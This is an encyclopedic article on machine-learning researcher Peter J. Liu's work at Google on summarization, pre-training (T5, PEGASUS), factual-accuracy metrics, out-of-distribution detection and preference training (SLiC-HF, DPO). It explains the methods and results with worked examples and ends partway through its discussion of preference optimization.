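# Peter J. Liu: research career at Google Brain and Google DeepMind, and work since

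## Education and early summarization research, to 2018

Peter J. Liu is a machine-learning researcher who has worked mainly on text summarization and on training language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. Most of Liu's published work comes from Google, where Liu worked in the research group Google Brain and later at Google DeepMind. Liu has since left Google and is now a co-founder of Twenty Labs.

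A University of Toronto web page by Liu describes Liu as a former graduate student of Radford Neal and Brendan Frey, specializing in machine learning. Neal's list, *Graduate students who have finished degrees*, records a master's degree in computer science in 2007, with Frey as co-supervisor. In the thesis, *Using Gaussian process regression to denoise images and remove artefacts from microarray data* (2007), Liu took a statistical method that fits smooth functions to noisy measurements and applied it to images and DNA microarrays, which are chips that biologists use to measure the activity of many genes at once.

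There is no public account of the next seven years. On 1 December 2014 Google applied for a patent on sorting messages, with Peter Junteng Liu (the full name on the thesis) as one of eight inventors. *Systems and methods for estimating message similarity* (Krka, Gilad and colleagues, 2017) describes a method in which a user picks one message and the software finds others like it by comparing vectors, lists of numbers that represent the words in each message. According to LLMpeople's *Peter J. Liu*, a profile in an online directory of AI researchers, Liu worked on machine learning for Gmail's spam filter before moving into research. The profile is a second-hand source, and the patent does not mention spam. There is no public record of when Liu joined Google or Google Brain.

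### Language models, pre-training and ROUGE

A language model assigns probabilities to text and generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The probability it gives to a whole output *y* for an input *x* is the product of the token probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

This product is the sequence likelihood. An output of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has a likelihood of 0.18. Long outputs have very small likelihoods, so researchers usually report log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the token probabilities, for which lower values are better.

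Pre-training means training a model on large amounts of unlabelled text before training it for a specific task. Supervised fine-tuning then continues the training on example inputs paired with desired outputs. This approach is attractive for summarization because unlabelled text is plentiful, while documents paired with good summaries are scarce.

An extractive summarizer copies sentences from the source, while an abstractive one writes the summary in new words. Abstractive summarization is harder, since copied sentences are at least grammatical and usually accurate. Researchers mostly score both kinds with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary written by a person. If the reference is "the court fined the bank" and the machine writes "the court fined a bank", four of five single words match (ROUGE-1), and two of four pairs of neighbouring words match (ROUGE-2). ROUGE-L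 uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, gaps allowed, which here is four words long. Results are usually reported as F1, which balances the share of the reference found in the summary with the share of the summary found in the reference, on a scale of 0 to 100. A summary with a similar meaning but no words in common with the reference, such as "judges penalized a lender", would score zero.

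### Starting from language-model weights

In 2016, systems for translation and abstractive summarization usually used a sequence-to-sequence model, a pair of recurrent neural networks. The encoder reads the input token by token and turns it into vectors, which the decoder uses to write the output. Such a model overfits easily when it has few paired examples to learn from. In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) had already found that recurrent text classifiers train more stably and generalize better if the network first learns to predict the next word. Ramachandran, Liu and Le (2016) extended this idea to sequence-to-sequence models, which have a decoder that classifiers lack, in *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning*.

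They observed that a decoder without its encoder is a language model of the output text, and that an encoder with an added output layer is a language model of the input text. So they trained two language models on unlabelled text, one for each language, and copied the word embeddings and first recurrent layer of each into the encoder and decoder. They also copied the output layer of the decoder's language model. The upper layers started from random values. During fine-tuning on paired examples, they continued to train the networks on next-word prediction, weighted equally with the main task, to preserve what the networks had learned in pre-training.

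Pre-training worked very well for English-to-German translation. On BLEU, translation's counterpart of ROUGE, a single pre-trained model scored 24.0 and 27.0 on two standard test sets, compared with 21.3 and 24.3 without pre-training. It beat the best earlier single model by 1.3 points on both. With a fifth of the paired data, the advantage over a model without pre-training grew from 2.0 to 3.8 points on the validation set. Language models trained only on the paired sentences, without the extra text, brought no gain.

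Results were weaker for summarization. On news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, the pre-trained model scored 32.56 on ROUGE-1, level with an earlier baseline by Ramesh Nallapati and colleagues (32.49) and behind that group's better system (35.46). The earlier baseline had the advantage of pre-trained word vectors and used more of each article's text. Ramachandran and colleagues therefore asked a human evaluator to rate 200 pairs of summaries, produced by their system with and without pre-training, without knowing which version wrote which. The evaluator rated the pre-trained version higher in 83 pairs, lower in 29 and equal in 88. It repeated itself in 68 summaries, against 109 for the version without pre-training. For summarization, pre-training on the dataset's own text did no worse than pre-training on a larger collection, which suggests that the gain came from making a long encoder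 easier to train and owed little to the additional text.

### Copying words and penalizing repetition

Even with pre-training, a third of the summaries contained repetition. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) addressed this and two other faults, using the same news data. The paper's baseline model got facts wrong. Given an article in which Nigeria's new president hoped to "thwart" criminals, it wrote a summary that described a plan to "destabilize nigeria's economy". It also could not write any word outside its fixed vocabulary, so it replaced the president's name with "UNK". Abigail See, the first author, began the work as an intern at Google Brain and continued it at Stanford University.

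Their pointer-generator network can copy as well as generate. At each step *t* the decoder computes an attention distribution $a^t$, a set of weights over the source words that add up to one and determine where it looks. See and colleagues used the same weights as copying probabilities. The network also computes a number *g* between 0 and 1, the weight on generating, and the probability that the next word is *w* becomes a mixture:

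$$P(w) = g\,V(w) + (1 - g)\,C(w)$$

Here *V*(*w*) is the probability of generating *w* from a vocabulary of 50,000 words. *C*(*w*) is the probability of copying *w* from the source, calculated by adding up the attention on every place where it occurs there. A rare surname that isn't in the vocabulary has a *V*(*w*) of zero, but the model can still copy it from the source.

Against repetition the network keeps a coverage vector $c^t$, the sum of all its earlier attention distributions, and training adds a penalty to the ordinary loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next word:

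$$\text{penalty}_t = \lambda\,\bigl[\min(a_1^t, c_1^t) + \min(a_2^t, c_2^t) + \dots\bigr]$$

The bracket has one term for each source word, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty applies only when the decoder returns to words it has already attended to. Skipping source words adds no penalty, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. With λ set to 1, about 3,000 extra training steps (about two hours) almost eliminated repetition. Giving the network the coverage vector without the penalty did not help.

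ROUGE-1 rose from 31.33 for the baseline to 36.44 with copying and 39.53 with coverage, well above earlier abstractive systems. Yet taking the first three sentences of each article scored 40.34. See and colleagues attributed this to news stories putting the important information first and to ROUGE giving higher scores to summaries that preserve the original wording. For example, "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" is a fair summary of one article in the data but scores zero against its reference. Preserved wording cannot fully explain the result, because the three-sentence summary also scored higher on METEOR, which gives credit for synonyms and paraphrases.

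The network was also less abstractive than its design allowed. It copied whole source sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the human-written references, and the average *g* fell from 0.53 at the end of training to 0.17 in use. Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan later confirmed this tendency to copy in *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention* (2019). They also found that grammatical summaries still contained factual errors, which they traced to attention jumping wrongly between parts of the article.

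### Writing Wikipedia articles from their sources

*Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences* (2018) treated a Wikipedia article as a summary of everything written on its topic. Liu and Mohammad Saleh were joint first authors, listed in random order, and Saleh became a regular collaborator, including on the summarization model PEGASUS. Two of the other five authors, Łukasz Kaiser and Noam Shazeer, had helped to invent the Transformer the year before. A Transformer uses attention instead of recurrence. Each token draws information directly from other tokens, and the computation required grows with the square of the text's length.

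The task was to write an article's opening section from its title and its sources. The team used the web pages the article cites and Google search results for its section titles as sources, after removing the article and copies of it. This gave about 1.87 million training examples. The median opening section has 78 words, while the median set of search results has 49,222, far more than any network of the time could process. Copying words from the sources was also less useful than with news, because only 59% of the words in the target text appear in the sources, compared with 76% for the CNN and *Daily Mail* data.

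Liu and colleagues therefore split the work into two stages. The first stage scores each source paragraph against the article's title. For every title word, it multiplies the number of times the word occurs in the paragraph by $\log(N_d/N_{dw})$, where $N_d$ is the number of paragraphs and $N_{dw}$ is the number that contain the word. Rare words therefore count for more. The system joins the paragraphs in order of score and keeps the first *L* tokens.

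In the second stage an abstractive model writes the text. The original Transformer has an encoder for the input and a decoder for the output. The team dropped the encoder, which removes nearly half the parameters, and joined input *m* and output *y* into one sequence with a separator token δ between them:

$$(m^1, \dots, m^n, \delta, y^1, \dots, y^\eta)$$

They trained the remaining decoder, a decoder-only Transformer, as an ordinary language model that predicts each token of this sequence from those before it. Given the source text and the separator, the trained model generates the output. During training, it learns from predicting the input tokens as well as the output tokens. They suspected that when the input and output are both in English, a separate encoder and decoder learn much of the same thing.

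Two changes to attention let the model handle even longer inputs. In alternating layers, tokens attended only to others within the same block of 256. In the remaining layers, a convolution merged every three neighbouring positions into one before the comparison, so attention still covered the whole text but used a third of the memory. Some versions also had a mixture-of-experts layer, a set of parallel sub-networks that added capacity. The best result for each design was as follows.

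| Model | Input tokens (*L*) | Log-perplexity | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent sequence-to-sequence | 500 | 5.05 | 12.7 |
| Transformer, encoder-decoder | 500 | 2.47 | 34.2 |
| Transformer, decoder-only | 4,000 | 2.22 | 33.6 |
| Decoder-only, compressed attention | 11,000 | 2.05 | 36.2 |
| The same, 128 experts | 11,000 | 1.93 | 37.9 |
| The same, 256 experts | 7,500 | 1.90 | 38.8 |

The plain decoder-only model scored slightly lower on ROUGE-L than the encoder-decoder, but it could handle longer inputs. The encoder-decoder did best at 500 to 1,000 tokens and could not learn at 2,000, whereas the decoder-only model kept improving up to 4,000, where the 16 GB of memory on each graphics processor ran out. The top-scoring model combined longer input, compressed attention and added experts, so its score does not isolate the effect of any one of them. Human judges preferred the best model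 to the encoder-decoder by 1.5 to 1, a much narrower margin than the 4.25 to 1 by which they preferred the encoder-decoder to a weaker model.

Choosing the right passages improved ROUGE-L scores more than all the work on architecture, which added fewer than five points. With the encoder-decoder held fixed at 500 tokens, taking the sources in their original order scored 4.0, while ranking them scored 34.2. A deliberately unfair selector, which ranked paragraphs by their overlap with the real article, scored 59.3.

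In a preliminary experiment, the team also generated whole articles. For "Wings Over Kansas", an aviation website, a model given only the title invented a chart-topping album in one attempt and a 2010 film in another. A model given source documents stayed on the subject but copied their advertising tone, calling the site the best of its kind.

Google applied for a patent on the design, *Attention-based decoder-only sequence transduction neural networks* (Goodrich, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020), which lists the Wikipedia paper's seven authors as inventors. The most visible early use of the design outside Google was OpenAI's first GPT model, introduced in 2018 and described by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They cite the Wikipedia paper twice, as evidence that Transformers do well at generating documents and as the source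 of the "multi-layer Transformer decoder" they use as their language model. Their explicit credit to the paper is limited to the architecture. They name Dai and Le among their closest predecessors in pre-training a language model and then fine-tuning it, and they credit other work for turning structured inputs into a single sequence. They did not need the Wikipedia paper's long-input methods because GPT trained on stretches of 512 tokens. They cite Ramachandran, Liu and Le only in a list of earlier uses of pre-training, as the example for machine translation.

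Liu also worked on medical data in these years. His page on the bibliography site CSAuthors lists a 2018 article in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*, and his page on Patent Leaderboard lists two Google patents on predicting and summarizing medical events from electronic health records. Each patent has more than twenty inventors, and Liu's part in the work is not public.

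## Pre-training for text-to-text models and summarization, 2019 to 2022

By 2019 pre-training was standard practice, and research groups were publishing new versions of it faster than researchers could compare them. A new model often changed the training objective, text collection and network design all at once, so it was hard to tell which change had helped. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) tested these choices one at a time in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. Liu was one of the paper's nine authors, all at Google.

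### T5

Their model, T5, takes text as input and produces text as output for every task, and a short prefix names the task. Given "translate English to German: That is good." it should write "Das ist gut." An article to be summarized follows the prefix "summarize:". For classification, the model writes the label as a word, and a similarity score of 2.57 becomes the text "2.6". Every task can then use the same network and loss function, which makes comparisons much cleaner.

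Pre-training has the same format. The software removes 15% of the tokens at random, puts a unique marker in place of each missing stretch, and trains the model to write out what is missing. In this example, capitals stand for the markers:

- **Original:** Thank you for inviting me to your party last week.
- **Input:** Thank you GAP-A me to your party GAP-B week.
- **Output to learn:** GAP-A for inviting GAP-B last GAP-C

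The last marker closes the output. Since the model writes only the missing words, its outputs are short and training is cheaper.

Raffel and colleagues started from a baseline with 220 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The designs in the table below need about the same amount of computation, and all were trained to restore missing text. The GLUE score is an average over a set of language-understanding tests, and the SQuAD score is the percentage of questions about a passage that the model answers exactly right.

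| Design | Parameters (millions) | GLUE | SQuAD | CNN/*Daily Mail*, ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 220 | 83.28 | 80.88 | 19.24 |
| Encoder-decoder, shared weights | 110 | 82.81 | 80.63 | 18.78 |
| Decoder-only, full view of the input | 110 | 81.82 | 78.94 | 18.61 |
| Decoder-only, ordinary | 110 | 74.70 | 61.14 | 17.93 |

In an ordinary decoder-only model, each token can attend only to earlier tokens, even within the input, so the model processes the start of a passage without using the rest. Letting every input token attend to the whole input removes this limit, and Raffel and colleagues credit Liu's Wikipedia paper with first proposing that design for text-to-text tasks. In the T5 comparison, the design did far better than the ordinary decoder but worse than the encoder-decoder. That comparison used inputs of at most 512 tokens, while the Wikipedia team's decoder-only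 model had its advantage on inputs of thousands of tokens.

The pre-training objective of restoring masked words scored 82.96 on GLUE, compared with 80.69 for continuing a text from its beginning and 73.17 for unscrambling shuffled words. Finer details made little difference. For example, removing 10%, 15% or 25% of the tokens gave GLUE scores within half a point of each other, so Raffel and colleagues advised choosing among such variants by how much computation they required.

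The team built C4, about 750 GB of English text from one month of web pages, for pre-training. They cleaned it with simple rules, such as keeping only lines that end in a punctuation mark and dropping any page with a curly bracket, a sign of computer code. Without the rules, the collection was eight times larger and gave worse results on every task. A smaller collection could do better than C4 if it suited the test. Wikipedia plus a set of books raised the score on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, from 71.36 to 73.24, almost entirely because one of its tests draws heavily on fiction. But pre-training soon uses up a small collection and has to repeat it. Repeating the text 64 times did little harm, but 4,096 repeats lowered the GLUE score by seven points.

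The largest T5 model has 11 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens. It beat the best results published as of 24 October 2019 on 18 of 24 tasks. It averaged 90.3 on GLUE and 88.9 on SuperGLUE; the previous best on SuperGLUE was 84.6, and people score 89.8. T5 set no record in translation, perhaps because its pre-training text was all in English. The gain in summarization was small, with ROUGE-2 on the CNN and *Daily Mail* data rising from 20.30 to 21.55 and ROUGE-1 barely changing. Size explains much, but not all, of T5's success. A 220-million-parameter model trained with the study's improved recipe scored 85.97 on GLUE, compared with 84.80 for the baseline trained on as many tokens. Google returned to the encoder-decoder design in 2025 with T5Gemma, which it made by adapting its decoder-only Gemma models.

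Liu had a supporting role in T5. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Liu prototyped an early version of the pre-training data and fixed problems with the SQuAD and CNN/*Daily Mail* tasks. Colin Raffel designed the project, wrote the paper and ran most of the experiments. Noam Shazeer contributed many of the ideas, including the text-to-text format, and Adam Roberts created C4. All nine contributors helped set the direction of the research.

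### PEGASUS

T5 handles summarization as one task among many. *PEGASUS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a pre-training objective designed specifically for summarization. The hypothesis was that a model learns a task faster and better if its pre-training resembles that task. Jingqing Zhang of Imperial College London and Yao Zhao of Google Brain were joint first authors, followed by Mohammad Saleh and Liu. It was Liu's first paper with Zhao, who later worked with him on SLiC, a method for training on human preferences.

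PEGASUS removes whole sentences from a document, leaves a marker at each gap, and learns to write the missing sentences as one continuous text. To make that text resemble a summary, the software picks sentences that look important. It scores each sentence $x_i$ of a document $D$ by its word overlap with everything else in the document:

$$s_i = \text{ROUGE-1}\bigl(x_i,\; D \setminus \{x_i\}\bigr)$$

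It then removes the sentences with the highest scores.

The team compared this rule with simpler ones on a smaller model and four datasets. Removing the opening sentences worked fairly well for news but much worse for instructions and personal stories. Choosing sentences by importance worked at least as well as choosing them at random on all four datasets. Masking single words, as Google's earlier model BERT does, gave much worse summaries when used alone. Combined with sentence removal, it helped early in training but hindered the model later, so the team left it out.

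The final model has 568 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues trained one version on C4 and another on HugeNews, a collection of 1.5 billion news-like articles, then fine-tuned both on 12 summarization datasets. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores.

| Dataset | Previous best | PEGASUS, C4 | PEGASUS, HugeNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (BBC news) | 45.14 | 45.20 | 47.21 |
| CNN/*Daily Mail* | 44.16 | 43.90 | 44.17 |
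| Newsroom (38 publishers) | 39.91 | 45.07 | 45.15 |
| Multi-News (several articles at once) | 43.47 | 46.74 | 47.52 |
| Gigaword (headlines) | 39.14 | 38.75 | 39.12 |
| WikiHow (instructions) | 28.53 | 43.06 | 41.35 |
| Reddit TIFU (personal stories) | 19.0 | 26.54 | 26.63 |
| BigPatent (patents) | 37.52 | 53.63 | 53.41 |
| Scientific papers | 41.59 | 44.70 | 44.67 |
| PubMed (biomedical papers) | 40.59 | 45.49 | 45.09 |
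| AESLC (email subject lines) | 23.67 | 37.69 | 37.40 |
| BillSum (US bills) | 40.80 | 57.20 | 57.31 |

PEGASUS's largest gains are partly due to weak previous results. On patents, a smaller Transformer with no pre-training scored 42.98, above the previous best, and it also beat the previous best on bills and instructions. XSum and CNN/*Daily Mail* are a harder test because the previous best there came from BART, another pre-trained Transformer. PEGASUS beat BART by two points on XSum and matched it on CNN/*Daily Mail*. However, the version pre-trained on news had far more news text than BART's other rivals, and the version pre-trained on C4 had almost no lead on XSum.

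The results with few examples are more impressive. After fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples, PEGASUS beat the previous best results on 6 of the 12 datasets. With 100 examples, it did about as well on 8 of the datasets as a Transformer without pre-training that was trained on the full 20,000 to 200,000 examples.

The team also asked crowd workers to rate summaries from 1 to 5. The news version scored 3.0 on XSum, 3.6 on CNN/*Daily Mail* and 3.2 on Reddit stories, against 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 for the human-written references. With 1,000 examples it still matched the references on the two news datasets, but on Reddit it scored 2.7 against their 3.3. Zhang and colleagues concluded that PEGASUS had reached human performance on these datasets. That is a generous reading, because they counted a model as human-level unless it was significantly worse at *p* < 0.01, a strict threshold that favours the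 model when ratings are noisy. By that rule the Transformer without pre-training, which scored 2.9, was also human-level on CNN/*Daily Mail*. The CNN/*Daily Mail* references are bullet points from the news websites, and readers may well prefer connected prose.

PEGASUS trained on inputs of 512 tokens, too short for a government report or a full scientific paper. In *Investigating Efficiently Extending Transformers for Long Input Summarization*, Phang, Zhao and Liu (2022) extended the input length to 16,384 tokens. To save memory, tokens in their model, PEGASUS-X, attend only within their own block of text, as in some layers of the Wikipedia model. Every other layer shifts the block boundaries by half a block, so information can pass between neighbouring blocks. A small set of global tokens carries information over longer distances, because they attend to the whole text and every token can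 attend to them.

In tests on a smaller model, this design trained almost three times as fast as Big Bird, another long-input Transformer, used little more than half the memory, and scored slightly higher on long documents. Further pre-training on inputs of 4,096 tokens helped a little, but for the same total number of tokens, pre-training only on long inputs did worse than starting with short ones. The finished model added only about two million parameters to PEGASUS. Phang and colleagues report that it achieved the best results to that date on government reports and PubMed papers, in some cases outperforming much larger models such as LongT5.

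### Summaries without examples, and wrong facts

PEGASUS still needs some example summaries. In *MeanSum*, Chu and Liu (2018) had already tried to train a summarization model without any. They wanted to condense eight reviews of a business into one new review that reflects them all. Eric Chu, of the MIT Media Lab, did most of his work on the paper as an intern at Google Brain, and he and Liu contributed equally.

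An encoder turns each review into a vector, and a decoder learns to rebuild the review from that vector. To summarize, the model averages the eight vectors and decodes the average. Because the same decoder has learned to write reviews, the result reads like a review. The model then encodes its own summary, and training pulls the summary's vector $h_s$ towards the vectors $h_j$ of the $k$ original reviews:

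$$\text{loss} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \text{rebuilding error}_j + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} d(h_j, h_s)$$

Here *d* is the cosine distance, which is small when two vectors point the same way. Both the encoder and the decoder start from the weights of a language model trained on reviews, much as in Liu's 2016 work with Ramachandran and Le.

Chu and Liu trained MeanSum on about a million Yelp reviews. They paid crowd workers to write 200 reference summaries, which they used only for evaluation. MeanSum scored significantly higher on ROUGE than a strong extractive system, and its summaries matched the reviews' average star rating more often than those of any baseline. Human judges rated MeanSum and the extractive system about equally on sentiment and information. MeanSum's summaries were more representative but more general than the extractive ones, which tended to cover only some of the reviews. In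 MeanSum's summaries, 78% of the two-word sequences and 99% of the four-word sequences appeared in none of the reviews.

New wording can introduce false statements. *Assessing The Factual Accuracy of Generated Text* (2019), by Goodrich, Rao and colleagues including Liu and Saleh, estimated that the 2018 Wikipedia model had a factual error rate of about 17%. The model gave the actor Peter Duryea his father's year of birth, for example. ROUGE barely registers such errors. If the reference is "Brad Pitt was born in 1963" and the summary has 1961, five of six words match, for a score of 0.83.

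Their alternative compares facts. A Transformer reads a text and lists its facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Brad Pitt, born in, 1963). With $F_T$ for the facts in the reference and $F_G$ for those in the generated summary, the score is

$$\text{factual accuracy} = \frac{|F_T \cap F_G|}{|F_G|}$$

Both sets include only facts whose subject and relation occur in both texts, so that each one can be checked against the reference. The Brad Pitt summary scores zero. To train the extractor, the team matched Wikipedia articles with Wikidata, a public database of facts.

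When the researchers swapped dates, places and people within real articles, ROUGE-1 stayed at 97 out of 100, while the best extractors gave scores of 57 to 65. The new metric's advantage was much smaller on real summaries. Four people rated the accuracy of 30 summaries of articles on varied topics, and the best version of the metric had a rank correlation of 0.45 with their ratings, compared with 0.44 for ROUGE-2. On 30 summaries about actors, the figures were 0.67 and 0.64. With so few summaries, differences this small do not establish that the new metric is better. The metric also ignores any claim that the reference does not address, so an invented film does not lower the score if the reference mentions no films.

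The idea of scoring facts one by one has lasted better than this metric. *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (2023) credits Goodrich and colleagues as the first to estimate the factuality of summaries against a reference. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) also split long texts into small factual claims and found that ChatGPT scored only 58% on biographies.

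### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

A model is more likely to make mistakes on inputs unlike its training data, known as out-of-distribution inputs. Liu worked on detecting them with Jie Ren, another Google researcher. The obvious method, flagging inputs to which a trained model assigns a low likelihood, can fail badly. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) tests this method on a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then shown pictures of house numbers. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5, but raw likelihood scored 0.095 because the model nearly always assigned a higher likelihood to the house numbers than to the kind of photograph it had trained on.

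The explanation is that a likelihood covers the whole input, including background that says little about what the input is. A plain background is easy to predict and can outweigh a strange subject. The remedy uses a second model, $p_{\theta_0}$, trained on copies of the data with random noise added. The noise is meant to spoil the subject more than the background, so the second model learns mainly the background. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

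$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

Suppose the main model assigns a photograph a log-likelihood of −1,000 and a house number −700, so the house number seems more familiar. If the background model assigns them −1,150 and −720, their ratio scores are 150 and 20, and the photograph now scores higher. If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels and the score depends only on the subject.

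This change raised AUROC from 0.095 to 0.931. Groups of classifiers did slightly better, at 0.937 to 0.946, but unlike the ratio, they need labelled images.

Later researchers have disagreed about whether the likelihood ratio is just a fix for low-likelihood tests. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that it is the principled method and that low likelihood was never a sound test, because deciding whether an input is unfamiliar requires some idea of what unfamiliar inputs look like. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) starts from the same position, citing the Neyman-Pearson lemma, under which a likelihood ratio is the most powerful test between two known distributions. In practice nobody knows the distribution of all unfamiliar inputs, so the test's accuracy depends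 on what is used in its place, which in the 2019 method is a model of noisy data.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022), by Ren, Luo, Zhao, Saleh, Liu and others, extended the detection of unfamiliar inputs to summarization and translation. A summarizer makes a long chain of predictions, so an unfamiliar input may reduce the quality of its output more than it would for a classifier, which makes only one. The paper introduced a lightweight detector and used it for selective generation, in which the system returns an output only if its predicted quality is good. Ren and Liu pursued the same aim in a 2023 paper in which a language model evaluates its own answers.

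## Learning from human preferences without reinforcement learning, 2022 to 2025

Likelihood is also an unreliable guide to the quality of a model's own outputs. Fine-tuning a summarizer usually raises the probability of one reference summary per document. It doesn't train the model to distinguish the better of two plausible summaries, so the model's most probable summary is often not its best. This affects beam search, which builds an output token by token, keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step, and returns the most probable complete one. A wider search considers more candidates, but beyond a certain width the results get worse. Developers had worked around this by adjusting scores for length and blocking repeated phrases.

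*Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022) introduced Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC), a third stage of training after pre-training and fine-tuning. A fine-tuned PEGASUS model generates several candidate outputs for each training document. The method scores each candidate by its similarity to the reference, using the vectors that the model's decoder computes for short stretches of text. Training then makes the more similar candidate in each pair more probable relative to the other.

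After calibration, searching more candidates gave better summaries in tests of up to 20, although the gains shrank after about ten. Calibration also made length adjustment unnecessary. Without that adjustment, the fine-tuned model's ROUGE-1 score on CNN/*Daily Mail* fell from 44.74 to 39.37, while the calibrated model's fell only from 46.49 to 46.44. In a two-billion-parameter model, calibration raised ROUGE-1 from 44.31 to 47.97 on CNN/*Daily Mail* and from 28.73 to 32.03 on Reddit stories, but only from 49.57 to 49.77 on XSum.

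These scores and SLiC's training signal both measure similarity to a reference. The method therefore cannot train a model to write better summaries than the references, which often come from web pages and can be poor. The same team then replaced similarity with human judgement. Both papers have six authors, with Yao Zhao first and Liu last, a position that often marks a senior role. Mohammad Saleh, Misha Khalman and Rishabh Joshi also worked on both.

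### RLHF and SLiC-HF

The usual way to train on human judgements was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, and a reward model learns to give the preferred output the higher score. The language model then writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring outputs more probable. A penalty keeps the language model close to the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model it started from. PPO uses a lot of memory because it typically holds four networks at once: the model in training, the reward model, a fixed copy of the SFT model for the penalty, and a value network that predicts from a partial text how well the finished output will score. Training is also slow, because the language model has to write each batch of outputs before it can learn from them.

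Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, replaced this process with an ordinary loss function. For an input *x*, a preferred output $y^+$ and a worse output $y^-$, the loss is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; \delta - \log P(y^+ \mid x) + \log P(y^- \mid x)\bigr) - \lambda \log P(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x)$$

The first term is a ranking loss, which is zero once the log-probability of the better output exceeds that of the worse one by the margin δ. Suppose δ is 1 and the two log-probabilities are −20 and −20.4. The better output leads by only 0.4, so the loss is 0.6 and training widens the gap. The loss reaches zero at a lead of 1, when the better output is about 2.7 times as probable as the worse one.

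The second term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on a reference text $y_{\text{ref}}$, weighted by λ. Like PPO's penalty, it keeps the model near its starting point, but it does not need a second copy of the model. The reference text can be a human-written summary or the model's own best-ranked output, and the choice made little difference.

The pairs can come from two sources. Direct training uses existing human comparisons, often between outputs of other models. It takes about as much computation as fine-tuning, but those outputs may differ greatly from the model's own. In the sample-and-rank version, the SFT model generates eight new outputs for each document. A ranking model trained on human comparisons then compares them in a knockout tournament, whose seven matches provide seven training pairs. The outputs are generated and ranked before training starts, so this work can be split across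 many machines.

Zhao and colleagues tested both versions on Reddit TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries. They used 64,000 human comparisons that Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had published with their 2020 work on RLHF. The summarizer was a T5 model with 770 million parameters, and the ranking model was a T5 with 11 billion. According to the ranking model, the SFT model's summaries beat the reference summaries 45% of the time, compared with 83% for the directly trained model and 86% for the sample-and-rank model. The directly trained model's summaries kept getting longer during training, so its result depended on when training stopped.

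The human evaluation is better evidence than the ranking model's scores, because the ranking model had helped train the system it was scoring. Raters chose the best of four summaries for each of 100 posts. They picked the sample-and-rank model's summary 73% of the time, the reference 13% and the SFT model's 5%. They also picked 5% of the time the summary from a model that had trained further on its own best-ranked outputs without learning from the worse ones.

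Raters also compared SLiC-HF with OpenAI's PPO model, which has six billion parameters:

| 770-million-parameter model | OpenAI model | Raters' preference |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT | 56% to 44% |
| SLiC-HF with a reward model | PPO | 56% to 44% |
| SLiC-HF with a ranking model | PPO | 66% to 34% |

Only the last result is statistically significant. The reward model scores one summary at a time, while the ranking model compares two. The ranking model's output matched people's choices slightly more often (73.2% compared with 71.3%).

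This is weaker evidence against PPO than it looks, because Zhao and colleagues used summaries that OpenAI had released instead of running PPO themselves. The two systems therefore differ in base model, size and training details as well as in method. With the reward model, SLiC-HF's lead over PPO was no larger than the lead its SFT model already had. Its summaries were also longer, at 37 to 38 words compared with 33, and among summaries of similar length the two systems did about equally well. The experiment does show that a much smaller model could match a well-known PPO system with far simpler training.

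### DPO and the choice of training pairs

In the same month, May 2023, a Stanford group published Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which also trains on pairs with an ordinary loss. DPO starts from a mathematical result about RLHF. For a reward *r* and a penalty of strength β, the best possible model is

$$P^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, P_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the SFT model with its probabilities shifted towards high-reward outputs. Turning the equation around expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, so no separate reward model is necessary. The resulting loss is

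$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{P(y^+ \mid x)}{P_{\text{SFT}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P(y^- \mid x)}{P_{\text{SFT}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. DPO compares outputs by how much more probable each has become since SFT, whereas SLiC-HF compares the probabilities themselves.

*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) brought SLiC and DPO into one framework. Tianqi Liu of Google Research, a co-author of SLiC-HF, was the first author, and Peter Liu was the sixth of seven. The paper described DPO as logistic regression on preference pairs and SLiC as almost a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that ignores examples it already gets right by a safe margin. It also introduced a version of SLiC's loss that measures probabilities relative to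 the SFT model, as DPO does.

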